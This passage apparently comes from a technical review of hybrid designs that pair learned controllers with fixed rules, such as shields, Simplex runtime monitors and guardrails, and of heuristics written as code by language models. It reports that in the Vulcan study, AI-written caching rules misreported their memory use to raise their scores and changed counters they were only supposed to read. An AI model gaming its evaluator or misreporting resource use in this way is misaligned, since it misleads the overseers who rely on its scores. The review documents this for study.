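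Survey answers suggest that these teams cared more about working software than about accountability. As their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Of the 31 respondents who said how they checked outputs, 74% relied on people and 42% used rules. Pan and colleagues suggest that rules can't judge work such as customer support, where a correct answer depends on expertise.

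The survey offers only indirect evidence of what stops companies from replacing older software. Just 39% of the teams had compared their agent with the existing software or human process, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. The old process often mixed several programs with human work, so there was no single heuristic to test against. Of the teams that evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. But the survey reached people who were already building agents, many through the researchers' own networks, and it would have missed teams that tried an agent and went back to their old rules.

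Rules written for agents also need maintenance. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) lists 118 failures of coding agents, nearly all from six weeks in September and October 2026, and the rules added in response. The largest group, 48 failures, came from outdated documentation. At least 13 of those recurred after a fix, and for the other 35 it was too early to tell or the records contained no evidence. The automatic checks sometimes blocked legitimate work, and one of these false alarms recurred weeks later. The records come from one developer and don't show how many failures the rules prevented.

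## Trials of designs that combine learned parts with fixed rules

In a hybrid design, engineers include fixed rules from the start, rather than after something goes wrong, so that a stated property holds whatever the model has learned. The rules may filter the model's actions, hand control to a simpler program, cap the size of the model's corrections, or take over when the model's uncertainty is high.

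### Filtering out unsafe actions

A shield is a program that works out which actions are safe and keeps a learned component from taking any others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. A shield in front of the learned component gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind it replaces the component's choice only if that choice is unsafe.

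An action can cause no immediate harm and still make a later accident unavoidable. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore defines a state as safe only if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system within the limits from then on, whatever the environment does.

Suppose a network opens and closes the valve that fills a 100-litre tank, which must never overflow. The valve lets in at most 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 94 litres. After the three seconds, the shield closes the valve as soon as another second of filling could take the level past 100 litres. The tank therefore can't overflow, however badly the network has learned its task.

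This proof depends on a correct description of the tank. If a technician fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres can take the level to 103. The proof also covers only overflow, so a network that never opens the valve satisfies the rule and leaves the tank empty.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) measured how much a shield helped a learned drone controller. On one mission, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and in 19 or 20 of 36 with it. In an average mission, the shield nudged the drone about twice and put it on hold more than twice. The shield keeps the network away from dangerous moves but doesn't teach it how to finish a mission, and the drone succeeded in only 94 of 180 shielded attempts across five missions.

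### Cooling within operators' limits

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system DeepMind developed to control cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible cooling actions. It then picks the settings that should use the least energy within safety limits.

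DeepMind and Google later ran live experiments at two other sites with Trane, a provider of building-management systems. According to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It chose target values for the equipment and decided which machines to switch on.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the controller had to respect limits on its own actions and on future sensor readings. Limits on actions always hold, because a program can rule out any setting outside the permitted range, but limits on sensor readings can't be guaranteed, because the system can only predict the readings. For instance, an operator can make sure that the controller never sets the chilled water temperature above 10 °C, but not that a server hall will stay below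 27 °C if a chiller fails on a hot day.

The survey also notes that these were two experiments, not a lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that evidence from working data centres is still limited. One method it reviews first trains a network by imitation, then corrects the network's chosen actions before they take effect. This method produced far fewer temperature violations than only penalising violations during training.

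*LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a plan for introducing learned control of liquid cooling in stages. Engineers first develop the safety rules in simulation, then try the learned controller on a small test rig. They next run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where a program logs its decisions and compares them with the existing controller's without acting on them. The learned controller gets supervised control of a non-critical part of the system only after that.

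### Handing over to a trusted controller

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler, trusted controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between the two. Aviation engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the high-performance controller may also be complicated conventional code or a human pilot.

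The monitor has to hand over control while the trusted controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a network drives a rover at up to 2 metres per second, and the trusted controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. At top speed, the rover needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the rover can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore hands over control whenever the distance is below 1.2 metres, so the rover always stops in time. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the rover would need 2 metres to stop from top speed and would hit the obstacle.

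Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems, one for a rover and one for a pendulum that must balance upright. The pendulum was simple enough for them to calculate a region of positions and speeds from which the trusted controller was certain to recover. For the rover, they set limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. They also ran the network in a separate compartment of the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack there would not disable the monitor. In both experiments, switching to the trusted controller prevented faults that the network would have caused.

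The guarantee assumes that the measurements are correct, that the model of the machine is accurate and that the trusted backup controller works from every state in which it may have to take over. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the last assumption, so even the backup controller can be a neural network.

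### Runtime assurance in flight

A sudden handover would interrupt a pilot who is flying close to the aircraft's limits on purpose. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore tested a system that blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. It predicts what would happen if the manoeuvre began now and computes a safety margin:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) }

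Here x is the aircraft's current state, and φ(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre. The first term, h_b, checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain, such as level flight. The function h measures how far the aircraft is inside its limits, and the second term is its smallest value over the next T seconds.

Suppose the limit is a ceiling of 20,000 feet. If the backup manoeuvre would level off a climbing aircraft at 19,700 feet, the margin is 300 feet and the pilot can continue. As the margin shrinks, the system gives the backup commands more weight, until they completely replace the pilot's.

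Singletary and colleagues installed the system on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The proof applies regardless of where the commands come from, so it would also cover commands from a neural network. However, it depends on the model of the aircraft, and a learned controller might approach the limits in ways that the tests with a human pilot did not include.

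Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights in a programme that led to mock dogfights, in which the AI-controlled jet and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software. But according to The Air Current, engineers left the jet's core system of "safety trips" unchanged when they added machine learning. This system, in use since the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits.

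Other tests expose the monitor to a planned failure. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes an August 2025 flight in which the defence company Shield AI's autonomous software steered a small aircraft toward simulated terrain and the safety layer intervened. Logan works for the company and gives no success rates. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which Collins Aerospace used an intentionally defective network, but it gives no numerical results. Such tests can confirm that the handover works only for the kinds of faults the testers chose to introduce.

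### A million decisions

A monitor also acts when it doesn't need to. Suppose it checks a million decisions, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. It then misses 5 dangerous decisions and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so 99% of its 10,094 handovers are needless. When safe decisions are this common, even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

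Operators who see a hundred needless handovers for every useful one will want to make the monitor less sensitive. Raising its threshold might, for example, cut false alarms to 0.1% but let it catch only 80% of the dangerous decisions.

| Monitor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Loosened | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 decisions a day, loosening the monitor cuts needless handovers from ten a day to one, but raises missed dangers from one every 200 days to one every 50. Everyone notices the drop in handovers within a week. The first missed danger may come months after the change and may not cause an accident, so the loosened monitor can look better for a long time.

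Loosening can be worthwhile. In this example, it avoids 600 needless handovers for each additional danger it misses, which may be a good trade if a miss means a slow database query, but not if it means a crash. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, gives the best possible trade-off between misses and needless blocks for a given monitor's score. To reduce both beyond that limit, engineers have to give the monitor better information.

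A ground-collision monitor for small aircraft has a similar problem. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated a NASA system that takes over and climbs when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. It prevented 98.45% of crashes in simulations that led to almost 50,000 activations. They also ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, none of which had ended in a collision, and found that it would have taken over at least once in 34.05% of them.

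A small error rate per check can produce a large one per flight. If a monitor made 40 independent checks per flight, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 33% of flights (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would have at least one false alarm. Most of the needless activations in the recordings happened near airports, for instance when pilots touched down and took off again or practised emergency landings. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce needless activations, and they have a good argument, since most simulated recoveries cleared the ground with plenty of room.

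The military version of such a system shows that a monitor can be worth having despite this trade-off. Its developers made it act as late as possible to avoid needless recoveries. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) credits it with saving 11 F-16s since 2014 and quotes an official who counted 15 people alive because of it. It monitors human pilots, so its record supports using the monitor and the backup manoeuvre but is little evidence of how often a neural network would trigger them.

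### Limiting the size of a correction

Some designs keep a fixed rule as the main control and use a network to adjust the rule's output. Microsoft's QO-Advisor, for example, can change at most one optimizer rule per job.

Another example comes from congestion control, which sets how much data a computer may have in transit on a network. The limit must be high enough to keep the link busy without overfilling the routers' buffers. Linux's default is a hand-written rule called Cubic. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Orca, a learned controller in which Cubic still makes the rapid decisions and a neural network adjusts them at longer intervals. This keeps much of Cubic's predictability and takes less computation than running a neural network for every decision.

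Suppose Cubic allows 100 packets in transit, and the neural network may change this by up to 20%. The computer then sends between 80 and 120 packets, whatever the network has learned. This limit is useful only if every value within 20% of Cubic's choice is acceptable. The engineer also has to check whether Cubic starts its next calculation from the corrected number. If it does, the corrections can build up, and five increases of 20% turn 100 packets into 249, even though each one is within the limit. An overall limit prevents this.

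A fixed rule isn't necessarily fairer than a learned one. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) tested how different methods share a link with Cubic. Astraea, a learned method, ceded bandwidth as Cubic filled the router's buffer, because its training had penalised delay. The human-designed BBRv3 took most of the link when the buffer was small. In either case, an engineer who wants fair sharing has to test or train for it. SIGOPS's *LDOS* describes one way to train a learned congestion controller for it, using feedback from a formal verifier.

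A limited correction also makes some faults easier to locate. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) adds a learned correction to the autopilot of a fixed-wing drone. A filter first removes possible corrections that it classifies as too risky. In 60 simulated runs comparing three controllers, the software recorded how often the correction was not zero and how often the filter had removed any. If a drone loses height while the correction is zero, an engineer knows to look at the autopilot first. The trial had only one run per controller in each scenario, so it can't separate small differences between controllers from chance.

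Designers can also limit a correction's effects rather than its size. In *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), a network learns alongside a trusted rule, such as an existing cooling policy, and must stay within a performance limit at every moment, not just on average.

### Falling back when the model is unsure

A system can also use the old rule whenever the model is likely to be wrong. The simplest version compares each input with the training data. If a model has learned only from file requests of up to 256 kilobytes and a 2-megabyte request arrives, the old rule handles it. This guarantees that the model never acts on a request larger than any it was trained on, but the model can still be wrong about smaller ones.

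A method called conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the average error rate. Suppose engineers have records of 99 dangerous situations, and a model has given each a risk score. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the fallback takes over at or above it. If a new dangerous situation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible places among them. It has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, so the fallback will take over in at least 95% of dangerous situations on average. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses a calibrated estimate of this kind to warn test pilots flying an aircraft with uncertain properties.

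The 95% guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the fallback will then take over in many safe situations too. A monitor that always hands control to the fallback also satisfies the guarantee. Because the guarantee is an average, the monitor could catch every danger in clear weather and miss half of those in fog, if fog is rare. Ray adds that once a monitor starts blocking actions, the model may propose different ones, so earlier records no longer represent the situations the monitor will face.

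Designs that rely on the network's own confidence can also fail, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A fallback triggered by low confidence would have helped the Go program KataGo only if its network had had low confidence in its evaluation of the surrounded stones. The drone shield in *Aero-VPA* included a limit based on uncertainty, but the researchers switched it off in the benchmark, so the trial doesn't show whether it helps.

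### Guardrails in an operating system

Saxena and colleagues propose guardrails for learned components in an operating system. Each guardrail specifies a property to check and an action to take if the check fails. Developers might require that a model's outputs be legal, that it perform better than a simple rule, or that no task wait more than 100 milliseconds for a processor. When a check fails, the system can log the event, go back to the old rule, retrain the model, or stop a less important task to free resources.

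Saxena and colleagues demonstrate a guardrail on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly. If LinnOS predicts a delay, the system sends the request to another drive with a copy of the data. If it wrongly predicts a fast response, the request waits at a slow drive. The guardrail checks the rate of these errors every second and turns the model off when the rate exceeds 5%. In the demonstration, the average delay fell after the guardrail turned the model off.

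This guardrail is only a few lines of code, which anyone can read. It responds after errors have happened, unlike a shield, which prevents bad actions, so it limits how long the model can keep performing badly. That is enough for storage delays, where one slow request does little harm. The example also has no condition for turning the model back on, so someone has to add one or decide when the model is fit to use again.

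A guardrail is especially useful here because nobody sees most of the decisions. A person can often tell when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, as SIGOPS points out, but a bad decision deep inside an operating system is hard to detect. The proposal is at an early stage, and its paper reports only this demonstration.

### Checking a driving planner

Self-driving cars have used written rules to check a learned planner, the component that decides where the car should go. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of rules that checks each plan and replaces it if it fails. The layer reduced collisions by 95% compared with the planner alone, and the combined system drove a real car in downtown San Francisco. This comparison doesn't show whether the combined system was safer than a planner made only of rules, the industry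 standard at the time.

*Lab2Car* (2024) describes a wrapper that treats a planner's output as a suggestion and computes a path that is safe and physically possible. Its developers used it on real cars with a learned planner and a classical one, neither of which could reliably produce a drivable path alone. The wrapper has several settings, and the strictest keeps the car behind other vehicles. The developers suggest relaxing the settings as the learned planner improves. Each relaxation would give the planner more freedom but remove a restriction that people could check.

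### How hybrid designs fail

A hybrid can follow all its rules and still do the wrong thing if no rule covers the situation. In simulations reported in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitoring the car's immediate safety was not enough to deal with faulty commands from the software that directs the journey. A car can, for example, take the wrong exit without coming close to another vehicle. The researchers added a separate check of the commands, but it too covers only what its designers anticipated. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a more basic limit, which is that a safeguard can stop only what the system controls, based only on what it observes.

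Fallbacks can also become outdated. Stockfish's developers left its old evaluation unchanged for years while they improved the rest of the engine. In a safety system, the machine itself may change. If engineers mount heavier equipment on the rover, the rover may need more than a metre to stop, and the monitor will hand over too late. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that engineers verify the fallback from any state in which it might take over, and confirm that it still suits the aircraft's operating conditions. Loosening the monitor makes an outdated fallback harder to notice, because the fallback then runs less often.

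Nesti and colleagues warn that a machine may become unstable if control keeps switching between two controllers. Suppose the monitor hands over at 1.2 metres and returns control to the network as soon as the rover has backed away to 1.21. The network drives forward again, and the rover jerks back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only at 2 metres, for instance. In the traditional Simplex design, the trusted controller never gives control back, which avoids the problem but leaves the better controller unused after a single alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control and to retrain the network in the meantime. Saxena and colleagues note that when a system has several monitors, fixing one violation may trigger another, so that the system swings between them.

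Splitting a decision between two components makes it harder to say who is responsible. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous turn and the monitor lets it through. The network's developers may have relied on the monitor to catch such errors, while the monitor's developers may have promised to catch only 95% of them. Brat and Pai say engineers must still assure the network even when a monitor watches it, and must include the monitor's own possible failures in the safety analysis. These recommendations divide the engineering duties, but they don't settle who should be held responsible if a passenger is injured.

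Defenders of hybrid designs accept that some faults may remain despite the rules. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still contain surprises and aims to keep them from affecting safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that design, testing and proof beforehand can't ensure that a system will meet only situations its makers expected, so it has to be monitored in operation. Saxena and colleagues point out that hand-written heuristics can violate the same properties, and a guardrail would catch those violations too. On this view, a hybrid may be easier to oversee than an unmonitored hand-written rule.

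### A limit on harm but no reason for a choice

Hybrid designs restore an important part of verification. An engineer can prove that the rover will stop in time without knowing anything about the network that drives it. The limit is also easy to correct. After a wet-floor accident, the engineer can raise the handover distance from 1.2 metres to 2.2, which affects only when the monitor acts. The proof still holds when the network's developers release a new version, whereas engineers would have to redo a proof about the network's own weights.

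Engineers can use the rules to explain an intervention, but not the network's decision that made it necessary. If the rover brakes, its log can show that an obstacle was 1.15 metres away and the limit was 1.2, but not why the network was driving toward the obstacle. When the network stays within the limits, the rules provide no explanation. If the rover takes a longer route after an update, for example, its engineers will have to investigate the network with the same probes, surrogate models and experiments they would use without a monitor.

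## Heuristics written as readable code by AI systems

Engineers can also keep the neural network out of the running system by having a language model write many versions of a heuristic as ordinary code, testing them, and installing only the best one. People can read and edit this code like a hand-written rule. Google uses such a rule to schedule work in its data centres.

### How the search works

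Google DeepMind's system for this is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It repeats a short cycle:

1. An engineer has marked the part of a program that may change and has written an evaluator, which runs a version of the program and returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt with other versions and their scores.
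3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with quick tests that weed out faulty versions.
5. The database stores the new version with its score.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, changed only 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of language model outputs. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs thousands of outputs.

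AlphaEvolve and neural network training both keep whatever improves a score, but AlphaEvolve produces a program, while training produces weights. Neither process requires anyone to have a reason for the resulting numbers.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, no further job can use that memory. AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing heuristic and found a formula that reduces this waste:

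score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same fraction for memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, and two machines could run it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before | 8 processors, 32 GB | 5 processors, 64 GB |
| c | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| m | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| m/c | 1.00 | 0.31 |
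| c/m | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Free after | 4 processors, 16 GB | 1 processor, 48 GB |

Machine A has the higher score. On machine B, the job would leave 48 GB of memory with only one processor to use it.

A reader can work out how the rule behaves in general. The sum of the two ratios is lowest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of both resources. Among equally balanced machines, the emptiest has the highest score. More free memory can lower a machine's score. For example, machine A would get −3.25 with 64 GB free instead of 32.

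A reader still has to check the arithmetic, because the code gives c a misleading name, "cpu_residual". A residual is what remains, but c is the share that the job would take. Someone who trusted the name would conclude that the rule favours the fullest machines.

Borg first finds the available machines that can run a job, and the formula only helps rank them. A bad score can therefore waste capacity, but it can't send the job to a machine that is unable to run it.

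Google's engineers tested the formula in a simulator, including on recent data that the search had not used, and then installed it everywhere. On average it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for that comparison.

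According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, the system is now a core part of the company's infrastructure and has improved the rules the Spanner database uses to reorganise stored data. Google's AI chips also now include a circuit that the system proposed and that the company's chief scientist called "counterintuitive".

### Magellan's inlining rules

Chen and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in Magellan to rewrite LLVM's inlining heuristic, which runs only after the same legality check as MLGO's network.

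To make programs smaller, the language model started from a rule that never inlined anything. When it could combine only 38 measurements prepared for neural networks, its rule made a search application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The reduction reached 5.23% after a day and a half when the model could examine the code directly. Chen and colleagues then had the model write only the logic and used a tuning program to set the numbers. With this change, the reduction passed 5% in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

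The finished rule has 143 lines, while the hand-written one has 2,115. The finished rule reduced the size of production programs by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for Google's network on the same programs.

When an AI system writes an inlining heuristic as readable code, an engineer can again trace its decisions. One such rule inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions, and any function of up to 150 instructions that has only one use. For most others, it adds up the instructions, counting a branch or call as 3 and a memory access as 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. The threshold starts at 25 and rises by 7 for each argument of the expected type, and by another 10 if that argument is a constant. Suppose a function has a sum of 40 and takes two arguments, both of the expected type. If both are variables, the threshold is 39 and the compiler doesn't inline the call,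 but if one is a constant, the threshold rises to 49 and it does.

The comments describe these values as open to tuning, but a small edit could cause a serious fault. The threshold starts at 25. If a programmer has marked a function to be kept small, the rule subtracts 20, and it subtracts another 5 if the function has more than five basic blocks, which leaves 0. The threshold's number type can't hold negative values. If an engineer lowered the starting value to 24, the result would wrap around to 4,294,967,295 instead of −1, and the compiler would inline even a huge function of this kind wherever a call passed no arguments. The code takes the larger of the result and 0 as a safeguard, but this fails because the wrapped number is also larger than 0. Tests of the current version can't reveal the fault because it never occurs with the current numbers, so it is visible only to someone who reads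 the code closely.

Making programs faster was harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck at a rule that made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same never-inline rule, failed to beat LLVM in 100 rounds, or about a week. It produced a 0.61% gain only when Chen and colleagues started it from the older model's best rule.

The numbers in the faster rule are hard to justify. The rule lowers the threshold when the calling function has more than 9,207 instructions, and multiplies it by 10 for "hot" calls. A call counts as hot if it runs more than an eighth as often as the function that contains it, which includes many ordinary calls. The multiplier of 10 was the highest value the tuning program could try, so a different limit might have given a different rule.

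Magellan's search for a register-allocation rule produced a much simpler one, which gives every value the same priority. That rule performed almost as well as the hand-written heuristic, so most of the heuristic's complexity was unnecessary on this workload.

Chen and colleagues warn that short code is not necessarily maintainable. The 143 lines serve a single goal, but a rule that had to balance size and speed, as LLVM's does, might be longer.

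### Vulcan's limits on generated code

Both of Google's evolved rules fit into a small slot in a larger program. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027; first posted in December 2025 and due at a conference in April 2027) tested what happens without such limits. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote caching rules for a simulator and was free to change any code.

Several of the rules, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored item but used up to 40. If a cache has a million bytes and each item takes 100, then 7,142 items fit with 40 bytes of bookkeeping each, but a rule that reports 16 can store 8,620. It finds more of the requested items because it exceeds the cache's size limit. This unfairly raised the rules' scores, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

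In a second experiment, a coding agent wrote ten rules. Four changed counters they were only supposed to read. Another could free the same memory twice, a serious error that the tests never triggered.

A network that only scores items couldn't have made these mistakes because it has no access to the bookkeeping. Free-form code is easier to read than weights, but it can fail in more ways.

Vulcan therefore lets the language model write only small functions that either rank a list of candidates or calculate one number. Ordinary code, written and checked in advance, collects the statistics and carries out the decision. The model must also use a restricted language, Anvil, which has no pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. If the supporting code is sound, a reviewer can know without reading a valid Anvil program that it will finish, stay within its own memory and release what it uses.

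These limits reduced performance only slightly and sometimes improved it. One Vulcan rule decides when a job with a deadline should run on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Its savings over a simple baseline were 4.9 times those of the best hand-designed rule and 1.7 times those of a rule from an unrestricted search. In a version with several regions, the unrestricted search saved about 7% more.

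Anvil guarantees safe execution but not good decisions. One Vulcan rule for placing data in fast or slow memory did slightly worse than a hand-designed system, even on the workload used to develop the rule.

Vulcan can also produce more code than people will want to review. Dwivedula and colleagues generated 32 caching rules, one for each combination of workload and cache settings, for $272. They consider manual safety review impractical at scale, which is why they built Anvil. Reviewers at least know that every rule has the same form and inputs.

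### Readable programs without a language model

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, restricted the code even further. Their programs schedule factory jobs by choosing among five dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. A search program tries different arrangements of if-else statements, and a statistical method sets the weights. One of the resulting programs begins by testing whether

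1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD measures how uneven the machines' loads are, JD does the same for the jobs' remaining times, and ST for the operations' lengths. If the sum is positive, the program picks the job with the most work remaining.

When all five quantities are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, so the program picks that job. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum is −0.133, and a second test leads it to pick the job with the fewest operations remaining. A factory manager can follow this arithmetic but may not see why a small increase in unevenness should change the rule so sharply.

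On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from a network choosing among the same five rules took 7.06% longer, and those from a conventional solver with a one-hour limit took 3.90% longer. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the solver's schedules took only 0.02% longer than the best known, while the programs' took 9.14% longer.

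The search ran separately on each problem, so each new problem could produce another program to read. Hu and colleagues limited the programs to four levels because people struggle to understand large ones. Their "policy verification" is a picture, not a proof, and it shows that the program's choices form clear groups. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

### Whether experts can understand evolved rules

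FunSearch's developers claimed that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested this claim on two of FunSearch's published heuristics. Both are meant to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item before the next one arrives. The usual heuristic, best fit, puts an item in the fullest bin that has room.

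The first heuristic, c12, packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of size 150, using eleven conditions on how much space an item would leave in a bin. Herrmann and Pallez found that ten of its lines never do anything useful and that the rest amount to a simple rule. The heuristic puts the item in a bin where it would leave at most 7 units, preferring tighter fits. If there is no such bin, it uses the first one where the item would leave more than 21 units.

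The reason is clear once someone simplifies the code. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can never take another. Instead of leaving so little space, the heuristic keeps the bin open for an item that fills it better. With 500 items, it used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, but with fewer than 90 it did worse because too few items came later to fill the gaps.

The second heuristic, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it calculates

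(b − C)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where C is the size of an empty bin. It reverses the sign unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so a bin's chance of getting the item depends on its neighbour.

Herrmann and Pallez, both scheduling experts, could not work out from the code what c14, an AI-written bin-packing heuristic, does. They ran it next to a simple rule that always uses the emptiest open bin and compared the two item by item. They found that c14 opened a new bin whenever the simple rule would have left less than about 20 units of free space in the bin it chose. That threshold appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that they had studied c14 as they would a black box.

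Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds. With the best settings, which took minutes to find on a laptop, it used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. The rule can also be adjusted for other item sizes. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) had already benchmarked evolved bin-packing heuristics and, according to Herrmann and Pallez, found that many did poorly outside the narrow set of cases used to evolve them.

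Their verdict isn't entirely negative. They accept that their work resembles what FunSearch's developers had in mind, where the system proposes a program and people extract the idea. Knowing that something could beat best fit may also have helped them. In workshop slides from July 2025, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, they had said that such heuristics are interpretable with expert help, though "not that easily".

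In *Barbarians at the Gate*, by contrast, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved algorithms for several computing problems and report that they readily understood all the results. One program assigns work to graphics processors in a zigzag, from first to last and then from last to first, and runs five times as fast as the version it replaced. A programmer can recognise a zigzag and explain why it balances the load, whereas c14 is arithmetic with no familiar technique in it. But Cheng and colleagues judged their own understanding. Herrmann and Pallez used a stricter standard, counting a method as understood only if a person can correctly predict its results.

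### Explaining and repairing evolved code

Evolved code often comes with explanations. In Magellan's rule for smaller programs, comments marked "Crazy Idea" introduce several features, including the weighted instruction count, and give reasons for them. But the rule survived because it scored well, and its score doesn't show whether those reasons are right. The same doubt applies to a language model's explanation of why it removed a post.

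When a heuristic is written as code, engineers can easily test the explanation in its comments. They can delete a weighting, rebuild the compiler and measure the size of the compiled programs again. If no program gets larger, the weighting was unnecessary, even if there is a reason for it in the comments. Stockfish's developers test simplifications in much the same way.

Reviewers also need to check the score itself. Cheng and colleagues write that common failures of this method include programs that exploit loopholes in the evaluator and programs that do well only on the test workloads. In Vulcan's caching experiment, the rule that exploited the loophole most got the best score. A reviewer could have caught the loophole by comparing the 16 bytes a rule reported with the memory it used.

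If evolved code is as clear as the Borg formula, an engineer can repair a fault by editing the line responsible. With c14, no line contains the threshold that needs changing. The engineer can run the search again with the bad case added to the evaluator, but the new program may differ from the old one on almost every line. The engineer would then have to test the whole rule again, as after retraining a network.
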